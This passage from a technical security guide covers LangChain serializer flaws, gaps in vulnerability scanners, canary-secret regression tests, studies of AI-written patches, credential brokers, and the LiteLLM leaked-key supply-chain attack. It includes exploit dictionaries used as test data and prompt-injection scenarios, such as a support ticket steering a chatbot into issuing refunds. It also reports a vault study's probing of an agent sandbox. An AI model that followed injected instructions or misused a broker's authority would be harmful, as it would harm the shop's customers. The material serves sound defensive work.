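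Upgrades can also remove protections. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) records that version 1.1.3 lifted the Jinja2 restriction. An application that relied on the restriction would have lost it in an ordinary update, so security tests are worth running after every upgrade.

The team also needs to check data saved before the upgrade. The December patch escapes dictionaries when LangChain saves them, so an older cache or document store may contain an attacker's dictionary without the escaping. The new loader cannot distinguish that dictionary from a genuine entry. By default, the loader won't fetch an environment variable for it, but a developer who turns that lookup back on could expose a key months after patching. Emptying a cache solves this, and the cache will refill. In saved conversations and documents, the team can search for entries of the type "secret", which don't belong in a customer's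 message.

### Replace old interfaces, and restrict input while waiting

A text search should find most uses of RunnableWithMessageHistory, astream_log() and version 1 of astream_events(). All three are deprecated, and the team can replace them with LangChain's newer streaming and memory features. The team can switch from version 1 of astream_events() to version 2 even before it upgrades langchain-core, because the December flaw did not affect version 2.

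If the upgrade has to wait, the shop's server can accept only a fixed set of fields, such as a message that must be a string and an order number that must contain only digits. It should discard everything else before it calls LangChain. According to OSV, applications that do this are unlikely to be exposed to the May flaw.

This restricts what customers send, but a model's response can also contain dictionaries. The developer would have to build a new message from the response, with only the visible text and the checked tool arguments, before LangChain streams or stores it. That is difficult with features that handle the response internally. The developer can also set "secrets_from_env" to false in the application's own calls to load(), even on unpatched versions. This doesn't change the calls inside LangChain. These measures are useful for a few days, but relying on them for months is risky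 because they work only if the team has found every path by hand.

### Why a clean scan is not proof

Many Python teams use pip-audit, a free scanner, to look for vulnerable packages. According to PyPI's *pip-audit* page, the tool checks which packages an application depends on but does not analyze their code. It reports a package only if a database lists that version as vulnerable. By default, it uses the Python Packaging Advisory Database, which the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA) maintains.

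The PyPA's record for the LangChain serializer flaw was late and incomplete. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026) gives a publication date of June 29, 2026, six months after GitHub's advisory. As of its last change, on July 1, it listed every version before 0.3.81 as affected, but no 1.x version. GitHub's advisory has listed both release lines since December. A reader could easily miss the gap because the PyPA record's description of the flaw is otherwise thorough.

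The PyPA was also late with two other LangChain records, but those cover both lines:

| Flaw | Disclosed | PyPA record | Delay | Release lines in the PyPA record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65106, prompt templates | Nov. 20, 2025 | July 7, 2026 | 229 days | 0.x and 1.x |
| CVE-2025-68664, missing escape | Dec. 23, 2025 | June 29, 2026 | 188 days | 0.x only |
| CVE-2026-44843, broad allowlist | May 8, 2026 | July 13, 2026 | 66 days | 0.x and 1.x |

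All three records appeared within two weeks, which suggests that the PyPA was clearing a backlog. These delays may therefore be longer than usual.

Despite the gap, pip-audit may still have caught the flaw, because the feed it reads also contains some records from elsewhere. Lightrun's *Automatically audit packages using both osv and pypi* reproduces a report from a team that ran pip-audit every day and got clean results. Dependabot, GitHub's alert service, then flagged a vulnerable package, and pip-audit found it too when the team switched to the OSV database. By May 18, 2022, PyPI's feed had GitHub's record of that package's flaw. The feed may have had GitHub's LangChain record as well.

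The gap also matters less than it did in early July. The PyPA's record for the May flaw covers every 1.x version before 1.3.3, so a scan of version 1.2.4 should now produce a warning, although for a different flaw. But a team that doesn't use the three deprecated features might tell pip-audit to ignore that warning, and no other PyPA record covers the later 1.x versions.

### Which scanners use which records

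OSV combines databases that include GitHub's advisories and the PyPA's, according to its *Data sources*, so a flaw missing from one may still appear in another. Running `pip-audit -s osv` checks packages against this combined collection. The audit component of uv, a newer Python package manager, supports only OSV, according to Docs.rs' *uv-audit 0.0.50*.

Commercial scanners can have different gaps. In May 2026, Safety's *langchain-core* page listed both release lines as affected by the December flaw, but only 1.x versions as affected by the May flaw. A team on 0.3.81 could have received a clean result from Safety while still exposed to the May flaw.

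Records can also list too many versions. OSV automatically generated another entry for the December flaw from the CVE record, using a product name in the NVD's format. The entry lists langchain-core 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7 as affected, although its description gives 1.2.5 as a fixed version. It also includes dozens of other LangChain packages, probably because they share a code repository. A team that still sees the warning after upgrading could conclude that the patch failed or, worse, start ignoring the scanner.

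GitHub's Advisory Database has also fallen behind. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reports that GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly number, but still could not keep up, and many reviews took several weeks. Existing Dependabot alerts kept working, but new ones could arrive late. Reviewers also often had to work out the affected versions themselves, because reports left them out or gave ranges that didn't match the actual releases. For a package this important to the application, it is worth following LangChain's own security advisories, which is faster than waiting for GitHub's review.

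A team can test its scanner by installing langchain-core 1.2.4 in an empty environment with no keys and running two scans:

```
pip-audit --aliases
pip-audit --aliases -s osv
```

The scanner's results should list CVE-2025-68664 by number. Version 1.2.4 has several known flaws, so a warning about a different one doesn't show that the scanner would have caught the December flaw. Even if the scanner lists this CVE, it may not catch the next flaw.

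### How a fix missed an equivalent path

Even when the version number is correct, the released fix may be incomplete. In the agent framework PraisonAI, the fix for CVE-2026-40287 restricted the loading of tools from local files but missed the code that loads tools for templates. A later advisory, for CVE-2026-44334, describes the remaining flaw as a bypass of the earlier patch.

To test both paths without a real attack, Garware used a harmless file that left a marker when it ran. Each path had a positive control, a permitted action that should succeed if the test is working. For PraisonAI, the control turned local loading on and checked that the file ran. The test then turned local loading off and tried again, with three possible results:

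- Violation: the control worked, and the file also ran when it should not have.
- No violation observed: the control worked, and the file did not run when local loading was off.
- Inconclusive: the control failed, so the test says nothing about the fix.

Without the control, a test that crashed before it reached the loader would look like a successful fix. Garware also ran the test in 14 situations, two normal and 12 with a deliberate fault, such as a missing function or a marker left over from an earlier run. All 14 gave the expected result. Each run used a new random value in its marker so that an old marker could not be mistaken for a new violation.

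The study also found mistakes in version data. The advisory history for PraisonAI listed 4.5.139 as the fixed version, but the check first appeared in the published package in 4.5.140. For a flaw in CrewAI, the CVE record gave no fixed version, and outside databases inferred that every release after 1.10.2rc1 was safe. In the test, 1.11.0 still wrote a file outside its permitted folder, while 1.11.1 blocked the write. A team that relied on either number could have installed a vulnerable version, believing it was fixed.

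Garware called PraisonAI's loading functions directly instead of sending a request through the server, and nobody else has reproduced the results. But the separate CVE number is good evidence that the missed path was a real flaw.

### How often AI-written patches meet only one goal

A team that can't wait for the maintainers might ask an AI coding agent to write a patch. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* measured how well this works for flaws that an attacker can exploit only through a model. Five security researchers reviewed 2,888 known flaws in AI-related software and found 41 of this kind. In 20 of them, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. The others involved database queries, tool use, and the display or parsing of output. The researchers added 75 flaws that did not depend on a model, all from LLM software.

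They wrote or collected 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests for these 116 flaws. They kept a security test only if its attack worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one, and a functionality test only if it passed on both. They also wrote variations on published exploits, which usually show only one way to trigger a flaw. The tests replayed the same malicious outputs each time instead of calling a live model, so the results were repeatable.

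Across 20 combinations of a coding agent and a model, the agents correctly repaired an average of 25.8% of the flaws that depended on a model, compared with about 37% of the other LLM software flaws. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 flaws. All four models tested are now out of date, and newer ones would probably do better.

Of the failed patches in the study, 72.3% met only one of the two goals, passing one kind of test and failing the other. The agents made 772 attempts on the 41 flaws, and 201 succeeded. Of the 571 failures, 469 produced a patch, and 339 of those patches met only one goal. That is about 51% of all 670 patches, successful or not. These shares are approximate because the study's failure categories overlap somewhat.

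Of the 339 patches, 219 kept the software working but let at least one attack through, and the other 120 stopped the attacks but broke a normal function. An agent broke a normal function this way in LlamaIndex, where a model's database query could create files on the server. Its patch rejected any query that contained certain words, including harmless queries with "attach" in a name. The developers' own fix made the database block the dangerous operation.

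An agent's patch for the chat application ChuanhuChatGPT sanitized the HTML in most messages but missed those that bypassed the sanitizing code. The patch blocked three versions of the attack but let another through, so someone who tested only those three would have accepted it.

Judging a patch only by the original exploit has the same weakness. In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the published exploit stopped working. Even by that standard, the best of 12 models repaired only five of 23 flaws. The same standard would have passed PraisonAI 4.6.31, which blocked the original attack but left the template path open.

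### A regression test with a canary secret

A regression test checks that an old flaw has not come back. For the serializer flaw, the shop's developer can use a canary secret, a fake key that reveals a leak if it appears in the wrong place. The test saves and reloads ordinary data that contains LangChain's marker key, "lc", and should get back exactly the same data.

```python
import uuid
import pytest
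from langchain_core.load import dumps, loads
from langchain_core.messages import AIMessage

CANARY = "canary-" + uuid.uuid4().hex
SECRET = {"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}
OBJECT = {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor",
          "id": ["langchain_core", "messages", "ai", "AIMessage"],
          "kwargs": {"content": "test"}}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("marker", [SECRET, OBJECT])
def test_marker_stays_plain(marker, monkeypatch):
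    monkeypatch.setenv("OPENAI_API_KEY", CANARY)
    data = {"order": 1042, "notes": [{"inner": marker}]}
    result = loads(dumps(data), secrets_from_env=True)
    assert CANARY not in repr(result)
    assert result == data

def test_real_message_still_loads():
    assert loads(dumps(AIMessage("hello"))).content == "hello"
```

The test uses two dictionaries from LangChain's published advisories. One is written to make the loader read an environment variable, and the other to make it create a message object. The loader should return both unchanged. The last function is the positive control, which checks that a genuine message still loads as a message.

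The developer should run the test on a vulnerable version first, such as langchain-core 1.2.4, in an environment with no real keys:

| Check | Expected on 1.2.4 | Expected on 1.3.3 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Secret entry | Fails, because the canary appears in the result | Passes |
| Object entry | Fails, because a message object replaces the dictionary | Passes |
| Genuine message | Passes | Passes |

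If the checks on the two dictionaries pass on 1.2.4, the test is not reaching the flaw, so a pass on the new version does not show that the fix works. An import error or a crash is inconclusive and should not count as one of the expected failures.

The test deliberately turns on "secrets_from_env", which is now off by default. With the setting off, if the escaping broke again, the loader would replace the dictionary with an empty value and the canary would never appear, so a test that looked only for the canary could pass. Requiring the loaded data to be identical to the original also catches this, but the canary makes the failure unmistakable. The application itself should keep the setting off.

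### Extend the test to streaming and storage

The example covers only direct calls to dumps() and loads(). To test the rest of the application, the developer can replace the model with a stub that always returns the same response, with the marked dictionaries in its tool arguments and "additional_kwargs". This test needs no prompt injection.

| Path | What the test does | What should be true |
|---|---|---|
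| Streaming | Streams the prepared response with each function the application uses | No event contains the canary, and the dictionaries are unchanged |
| Message history | Sends the response, then starts another turn | The next prompt has no canary and no new message objects |
| Cache | Asks the same question twice | The cached answer matches the original |
| Document store | Saves a document with the dictionaries in its metadata, then loads it | The metadata is unchanged |
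| LangGraph checkpoint | Saves the dictionaries in the agent's state, then resumes the agent | The state is unchanged |

The response should come back as a normal message object, and only the dictionaries inside it have to remain plain data. The developer should also test these dictionaries in different positions, such as the whole of "additional_kwargs" and inside a list, because LangChain's code may handle those positions differently.

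Each path needs its own test run on a vulnerable version, and 1.2.4 may not be the right one for all of them. The three deprecated features had a flaw that lasted until 1.3.3, so 1.3.2 is a better choice for testing it. Tests of LangGraph's checkpoint package need an old version of that package. If a path's test passes on every old version, either the path was never vulnerable or the test doesn't reach the loader, and the developer has to read the code to find out which.

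These tests should run in a container with no network access, because some classes contact a server when a program creates them. The container stops them from sending anything out and makes an unexpected connection attempt easier to notice. An application can hide the resulting error, so the network logs are also worth checking. Tracing should be off, or the test will report LangSmith's own connection attempts.

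The container should replace every secret the application normally has with a different canary value, stored under the same name. A class that reads its own key from the environment would not read a canary stored under the wrong name. Using different values also shows which key leaked.

### What the canary test can miss

The canary test covers only the paths and dictionaries that the developer includes. The December version of LangChain would have passed a test with the dictionaries from its advisory, but other crafted dictionaries got past the escaping until May. The test also can't show how easily an attacker could get a real model to produce such a dictionary. It checks only the serializer, so a template that reads an environment variable or a link that contains a key would need a separate test.

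Differences between the test setup and production can hide a flaw too. If the test keeps conversations in memory and the shop keeps them in a database, different code may save and load them. Running the test against a copy of the production setup, with fake keys, takes more work but covers the code the shop relies on.

### What searching the code can miss

Searching for sinks such as load(), eval() and pickle can reveal paths that the test left out, and is the best way to look for a missed path like PraisonAI's. The developer reads the maintainers' fix, notes which operation it protects, and looks for other functions that reach the same operation.

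A search of only the team's own code will miss the calls that LangChain makes internally, including those in its streaming and history features. Searching every installed package finds these calls, along with many irrelevant ones. A search can also miss dangerous functions with harmless names, such as the SymPy function that ran text as Python code. Search results don't show whether untrusted data can reach a line, so someone has to trace the data by hand.

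### What fuzzing can miss

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It suits the serializer well because the rule to test is simple. Any plain data that LangChain saves and reloads should come back unchanged. A fuzzer can try combinations of nested dictionaries that no developer would write by hand.

Purely random data would almost never trigger the flaw. If a fuzzer generates one two-letter key and one four-letter key, both in lowercase, the chance that they are "lc" and "type" is 1 in 26⁶, or about 1 in 309 million, and the values must also be right. The developer should therefore give the fuzzer LangChain's reserved words to combine with random data. A fuzzer given those words might have found the crafted dictionaries behind the May bypass.

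Fuzzing covers only the functions that the developer connects to it and detects only the effects that the developer programs it to check. If the loader created an object that contacted a server, but still returned the original data, a fuzzer that only compared input with output would report no problem.

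## How can keys be kept away from model output, and what limits the damage if one leaks?

The most reliable way to keep a key out of model output is to keep it out of the process that handles the output. A credential broker does this by running as a separate service that attaches the real key to approved requests, so the model and the framework never hold it. Simpler designs, such as wrappers that hide a key when a program prints it, prevent specific accidents but leave the key readable by other code in the process.

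A broker can also fail. The damage from a leak depends on what the key permits, how soon it expires and how quickly its owner revokes it. LiteLLM's developers exposed a key in May 2026 and removed it from view, but forgot to revoke it. In October, an attacker used it to release a version of LiteLLM that stole users' credentials.

### Who can read the key in each design

Environment variables are the most exposed design, since all code in the process can read them.

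A secret manager is a service that stores keys in encrypted form, controls which programs may fetch them and records each fetch. If an application fetches a key directly into memory, an attacker can't read it from the application's environment variables. Many teams lose this benefit by having the manager copy the keys into environment variables at startup. Even if the key is only in memory, code running in the process can find it there or fetch it again, because the manager checks only which machine or account made the request.

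A wrapper type is an object that holds a key and hides it when a program prints the object. LangChain's OpenAI model class uses one from Pydantic called SecretStr:

```python
from pydantic import SecretStr

key = SecretStr("sk-fake-98765")
print(key)                     # **********
print(key.get_secret_value())  # sk-fake-98765
```

Haystack, deepset's open source LLM framework, has a Secret class that mainly prevents keys from being saved by accident. `Secret.from_env_var("OPENAI_API_KEY")` creates an object that contains only the environment variable's name. Haystack looks up the value when a component calls `resolve_value()`, so a saved pipeline contains the name and not the key. `Secret.from_token()` stores the key itself, and Haystack raises an error if a program tries to save that object.

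LangChain's "secrets_map" limits which keys the loader supplies to saved data. If the shop's developer puts only the OpenAI key in the map, the loader won't supply the order system's password to a malicious entry that names it, as long as the environment lookup stays off. The map doesn't restrict other code, including the constructors of permitted classes, and the developer still has to get the keys from somewhere, often an environment variable.

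| Design | What the framework's process holds | Who or what can still get the key |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Every key, by name | Any code in the process, and usually the programs it starts |
| Secret manager that loads keys into the process | The keys it has fetched | Code that reads memory or asks the manager again |
| Wrapper type | The key, inside an object that prints as asterisks | Code that calls the unwrapping method |
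| Secret map | The keys in the map, and often their original copies | Saved data that names an entry in the map, and other code in the process |
| Credential broker | At most a credential for the broker | Someone who breaks into the broker |

### Why a wrapper does not stop code in the same process

The application has to send the real key to OpenAI with each request, so some code must be able to unwrap it, and Python does not restrict which code can. A package installed to format dates can call `get_secret_value()` just as the OpenAI client does. It can also read the environment variable that the key came from, or inspect the outgoing request after the client has added the key.

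The malware in the October release of LiteLLM could steal keys without unwrapping anything. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it collected data including environment variables, SSH keys, passwords saved in browsers and the provider keys in the LiteLLM proxy's database. On cloud servers, it also requested the machine's temporary credentials, which an attacker could use to get every key that the machine is allowed to fetch from a secret manager.

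Wrappers are still worth using. When agent skills leaked credentials by accident, the usual cause was a log or debug message, and a wrapper prevents the simplest form of that mistake with almost no effort. But it protects only the wrapped object. If the developer unwraps the key to build a connection string, an error message that includes the string will contain the full key.

### One request through a broker

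Suppose that the shop moves its order system password into a broker, and a customer asks where order 1042 is.

1. The model outputs the name of an action, "look_up_order", and the order number. It supplies no address and no credential.
2. The application sends both to the broker, along with the customer's identity from her login session. The identity can't come from the model, because injected text could change it.
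3. The broker checks its policy. The chatbot must have permission for this action, the order number must contain only digits, and the order must belong to this customer. If any check fails, the request ends here.
4. The broker builds the request to the order system, using an address from its own settings, and attaches the password.
5. The order system replies to the broker, which copies the delivery date and status into a new response. It discards headers, cookies and raw error messages, since any of these might contain the password.
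6. The framework receives the cleaned response and passes it to the model.

The framework can now log, save or display everything it has without exposing the password. An attacker exploiting a flaw like the one in LangChain's loader would not find the order system's password in the environment.

The broker has to run separately from the chatbot, ideally on another machine or at least under another user account. A broker that is only a Python module inside the chatbot offers little more protection than a wrapper. The broker should also use few outside packages, since their code runs alongside the keys. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package that ran when a program imported it. LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly instead of importing the package.

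The broker's logs can leak keys too. LiteLLM's gateway acts as a partial broker, and in March 2026 its developers disclosed that some of its logs and traces could include complete request headers, with API keys in plain text. This happened when a custom guardrail, a check that an operator adds to the gateway, returned the whole request as its result.

### What the vault study tested

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, which is made by their employer, Corvic. The product's agents write and run Python code in a sandbox, and the code receives only the names of "connectors", which are records of the outside services it may use. When the code sends a request to a connector's declared host, the vault adds the key outside the sandbox.

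Their threat model has five stages. First, someone introduces a key, for example by pasting it into a prompt. Second, the key spreads into histories, logs and generated code. Third, something triggers its misuse or exposure, such as a prompt injection or an ordinary model error. Fourth, the key lets whoever uses it read, change or delete data. Fifth, it keeps working outside the application until someone revokes it. They argue that a vault can eliminate the first two stages, because a key that never enters the model's context or the agent's runtime can't be copied from there. They do not claim it solves the last two.

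Two experiments on September 27, 2026, included 16 scored probes in total. One used a connector for FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic data service, and the other used a connector for GitHub. The secure result for each probe was defined before the probe was run.

| What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Request the user's account details from GitHub | Succeeded, although the code supplied no key |
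| Search the sandbox's 20 environment variables | Nothing resembled a secret |
| Look in 12 common locations for credential files | None of the files existed |
| Send requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive | No key came back |
| Request OpenAI's list of models | OpenAI refused because the request had no key |
| Request cloud credentials from Amazon's and Google's internal addresses | Both requests timed out after six seconds |

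All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. The successful GitHub request is important because a sandbox with no working key could have passed the other checks.

The FRED experiment lacked such a control. FRED requires the key in the web address, but the connector was set up to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration failure with a secure outcome. The failure also weakens the other results from that experiment, because FRED's error does not show whether the vault had attached a key. The GitHub experiment, with two echo services and one unrelated service, is therefore better evidence that the vault sends a key only to the right host.

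The search could also have missed a FRED key. The researchers looked for suspicious variable names and the prefixes of common keys, but FRED's keys are plain strings of 32 letters and digits. A canary secret with a known value would have let them search for the exact string.

The study has no measured baseline. Kenney and colleagues did not run the probes on an application that keeps its keys in environment variables, or on a competing vault. Their "base" scores are their own ratings of eight threats, calculated as likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. They rated a secret pasted into a prompt at 25 without the vault and 4 with it. Indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12, and a connector with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. Connector misconfiguration improved by the fewest points, from 9 to 6, although they write that prompt injection and excess permissions improved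 least. Those two threats have the highest remaining scores, which is probably the more useful point.

The researchers did not test redirects, DNS rebinding or an attack on one of the permitted services. They also did not run prompt injections against an agent that used the vault, which they consider the most valuable next step. The experiments are good evidence that code in this sandbox could use a GitHub key but could not find it in the usual places. They don't show how well the vault would resist a determined attacker, or whether it is safer than other brokers.

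### Misusing the broker without seeing the key

An attacker may not need the key if the broker will use it on request. Hidden instructions in a support ticket could make the model ask for a refund on someone else's order, and the broker would attach the key and send the request. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none.

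The objection is correct if the broker accepts any request from the chatbot. The usual remedy is to give each agent only the actions it needs and to have ordinary code check every request. The shop's chatbot needs to look up the current customer's orders, but it doesn't need to list all orders, change an address or issue refunds, so the broker shouldn't offer it those actions. Kenney and colleagues likewise recommend checks outside the model on the host, the type of request, the amount of data and the user's rights. They cite a test of ten defenses against prompt injection that found none robust, so relying on the model to refuse injected instructions would be unwise.

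Some agents need to take dangerous actions. If the shop wants its chatbot to handle refunds, the broker can hold each request until an employee approves it. Kenney and colleagues would also require approval for actions such as transferring money, deleting data, exporting it in bulk, changing permissions and publishing outside the company.

Approval works only if the employee sees what the broker will send. The screen should take the order, amount and destination account from the request itself, because an attacker who influences the model could also influence its explanation. The broker must then send exactly that request. Approval also stops being useful if employees see hundreds of requests a day and start clicking "yes" without reading them. The shop could let small refunds to the original card go through automatically, up to a daily limit, and require approval for the rest.

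An injected prompt could still make the chatbot look up the current customer's order and put her address in a link. But the broker limits the loss to what the chatbot is allowed to do for that customer. The attacker also can't take the password and use it later, and the broker logs each request.

### Why a broker needs protection of its own

A broker is an attractive target because it holds many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June 2024, the company disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their keys.

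The exposed LiteLLM gateways that Wiz scanned illustrate the same risk. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes two further flaws from that research. An endpoint for connecting tools accepted any token as a valid login (CVE-2026-59822), and hundreds of gateways on the public internet were exploitable this way. The custom guardrails feature let a logged-in user run code with full control of the server (CVE-2026-59821).

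For a small application with one low-value model key, a badly maintained broker could be worse than keeping the key in an environment variable and setting a spending limit on it. A broker is much easier to justify when several applications share services, or when one key can move money or read every customer's data. In either case, the broker should be unreachable from the public internet and should require each application to prove its identity.

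### Narrow keys and short-lived tokens

A team can limit the damage from a leak by giving each service its own key with only the permissions it needs. For example, the job that indexes old support tickets should not use the chatbot's key. If one key leaks, the team can revoke it without stopping the other services, and the provider's records will show which service it came from.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a leaked credential works. An application proves its identity to an issuing service, which returns a token that expires after, say, 15 minutes, and the application requests a new one when needed. The issuer can also limit each token to certain actions or data. OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, works roughly like this, although an application often holds a longer-lived "refresh token" to get new ones. The refresh token needs as much protection as a permanent key, and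 a broker is a good place to keep it.

Expiry is particularly useful against leaks from output handling, because many of them leave a copy that someone finds later. If a trace contains a 15-minute token, a contractor who opens the trace the next day can't use the token. Expiry helps much less against an attacker running code in the process, since that code can usually request new tokens for as long as it runs.

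In this example, a thief gets the chatbot's credential for a shop's order system. The shop has 50,000 orders, the thief can read 100 a minute, and the shop notices the theft after 30 days. With the broad key, the thief can read every order and issue refunds, whereas the narrow token gives access only to the three orders of the customer in the current chat.

| Credential | Orders the thief can read | Can the thief issue refunds? |
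|---|---|---|
| Broad and permanent | All 50,000, in 8 hours and 20 minutes | Yes, for 30 days |
| Broad, expires in 15 minutes | At most 1,500 | Yes, for at most 15 minutes |
| Narrow and permanent | Three, plus any that the customer places in the next 30 days | No |
| Narrow, expires in 15 minutes | Three | No |

The time limit alone cuts the period of misuse from 30 days to 15 minutes, but a fast thief can still get data from 1,500 orders. In one case, a bot tested a planted Amazon key within ten seconds of collecting it. In this example, narrowing the permissions therefore protects the order data more than shortening the lifetime does. If nobody found the leaked copy for a week, even a 15-minute token with broad permissions would be harmless.

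Many older services offer only keys with full access and no expiry. The shop can then keep the broad key in the broker and enforce the narrow permissions there. This protects the shop if the chatbot is compromised, but not if the broker is.

### Spending limits and outbound connections

When a model API key is stolen, the main loss is often the bill the thief runs up. A usage limit restricts the thief only if the model provider enforces it, or if a gateway enforces it and the key works only through that gateway. A limit in the chatbot's own code doesn't help, because a thief with the provider's key can call the provider directly.

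Spending limits for each user make it harder for one attacker to use up the whole budget and take the chatbot offline. In September 2026, LiteLLM added controls that tie spending on a shared agent to the person or department behind each request. The shop could allow each customer 50 cents of model use a day and set a higher limit for the chatbot as a whole. An alert at half the usual limit would give the team time to check whether the spending comes from a thief or from extra traffic during a sale.

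Outbound restrictions limit where a server can send data. The shop's chatbot has to reach only four services, so a firewall can block every other destination, including the internal address that supplies temporary cloud credentials. The LiteLLM malware sent what it collected to a domain with LiteLLM's name in it. A person reading a network log might have overlooked that domain, but a firewall that allowed only an exact list of hosts would have blocked it.

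The restriction has gaps. A permitted service may forward data elsewhere, as Microsoft Teams did in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. A thief might also upload data to their own account at a permitted model provider, because a simple firewall checks the destination but not who owns the account. A permitted server can also redirect a request to a different server. The broker should refuse to follow such a redirect, or at least remove the key first. A firewall on the server has no effect on the customer's browser, so the chatbot still needs its own rules for links and images.

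### How LiteLLM's exposed key led to a malicious release

On May 27, 2026, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained an administrator's key to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental internal tool for running coding agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that colleagues deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it.

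Deleting the file did not remove it from the repository's public history, where the original commit stayed until October 22. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) quotes an earlier version of LiteLLM's account, which described the commit as "force-pushed over", meaning that a rewritten history had replaced it. LiteLLM later corrected this. Either way, anyone could have copied the key in the first three hours.

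On October 10, more than four months after the exposure, an attacker used the key to take control of the Agent Platform. The platform held a GitHub token because its agents proposed code changes there. This was the login token of the GitHub organization's owner, so the attacker gained control of all LiteLLM's repositories. Tokens of this type also let the holder make sensitive changes without GitHub's usual request to log in again. LiteLLM could have used a token limited to certain repositories and actions.

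That evening, the attacker used this access to add workflows (scripts that GitHub runs automatically) to two internal repositories. The workflows sent the secrets they could access to an outside address, and the attacker obtained two engineers' tokens. Minutes later, the attacker deleted the records of these runs. In *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, Zanki (2026), of the security company Socket, describes finding evidence of the runs after the attack.

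LiteLLM's release process normally built the software only from LiteLLM's own GitHub organization, BerriAI. On October 21, the attacker changed it to allow builds from elsewhere. GitHub first rejected the change because it lacked the required review, but the attacker forced it through with the owner's token, which could override that rule. The attacker then had the release process build from a lookalike organization called Berri-AI.

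Releases had also required approval from a special account that works only on a device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. The old rule might not have stopped the attack, since Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule.

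Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and Docker images followed at 11:46. LiteLLM's own systems had built and signed the release, so a user who checked its signature would have found nothing wrong. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, and LiteLLM had removed or replaced the Docker images by 14:20.

Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware ran every time Python started on an affected machine, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. The malware also installed a backdoor, so uninstalling the package might not have removed the attacker's access.

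Martin (2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. Tokens that expired after 15 minutes would have limited the value of the first batch of stolen credentials, although the malware could have collected new ones each time Python started.

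The incident did not involve prompt injection or other manipulation of model output, but it is relevant because a leak through a chat reply would leave the key's owner in the same position as LiteLLM in May, with an unknown person holding a working key. A broker might not have helped, since the attacker had an administrator's key to the system that held the GitHub token. Revoking the exposed key in May would have blocked this route. A GitHub token limited to proposing changes in a few repositories would not have given the attacker direct access to the release process.

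LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key, and on November 15 it stopped using a stored signing key. That leaves one less secret to steal, but it would not have prevented the October release, which the attacker made with LiteLLM's own release process.

### Revoke, replace, review, then clean up

In May, LiteLLM's developers began with the cleanup, which was the least urgent step. Deleting the file made the problem look solved, and the key kept working. A safer order is:

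1. Revoke the leaked key.
2. Replace it with a new one.
3. Review how anyone used the old key.
4. Clean up the remaining copies.

Revoking the key first may take the application offline for a few minutes, but this is usually worth it if strangers may already have the key. Some providers allow two active keys at once, so a team can install the new key before revoking the old one. This is reasonable if the old key can do little harm and the team revokes it within the hour. After revoking the key, the person responsible should make a request with it and check that the provider rejects it. LiteLLM's developers had noted that their key needed revoking, and this test would have shown that it still worked.

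The replacement key must go onto a clean system, because an attacker who still controls the machine will collect the new key too, as the attackers who modified RAGFlow's settings could have done. After the October release, this meant rebuilding affected machines before giving them new credentials. Replacing a key is also a good time to narrow its permissions, since someone has to set up the new one anyway.

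The review should start from the time of the exposure, not its discovery. For LiteLLM's key, that meant going back to May 27. It should also cover every credential that the leaked one could reach. Here, one key led to the owner's token, which led to two engineers' tokens and to other internal systems. The provider's records are more reliable than those on the affected system, which an attacker may have deleted, as this one did with the workflow runs.

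If the team can't determine from the review what the attacker reached, it should assume the attacker reached everything. In October, LiteLLM removed every member but one from its GitHub organization and, as Jensen and Wang describe, acted as if the attacker had stolen every token the company had. It also told anyone who had installed version 1.107.0 on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key that the computer could reach.

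Cleanup comes last because it doesn't remove copies that strangers have already made, and deleting records too early can destroy evidence for the review. The places to check include the code repository's full history, logs, traces, caches and saved conversations. Cleanup still matters after the old key stops working because the same records may contain customers' addresses or private messages, which can't be revoked.
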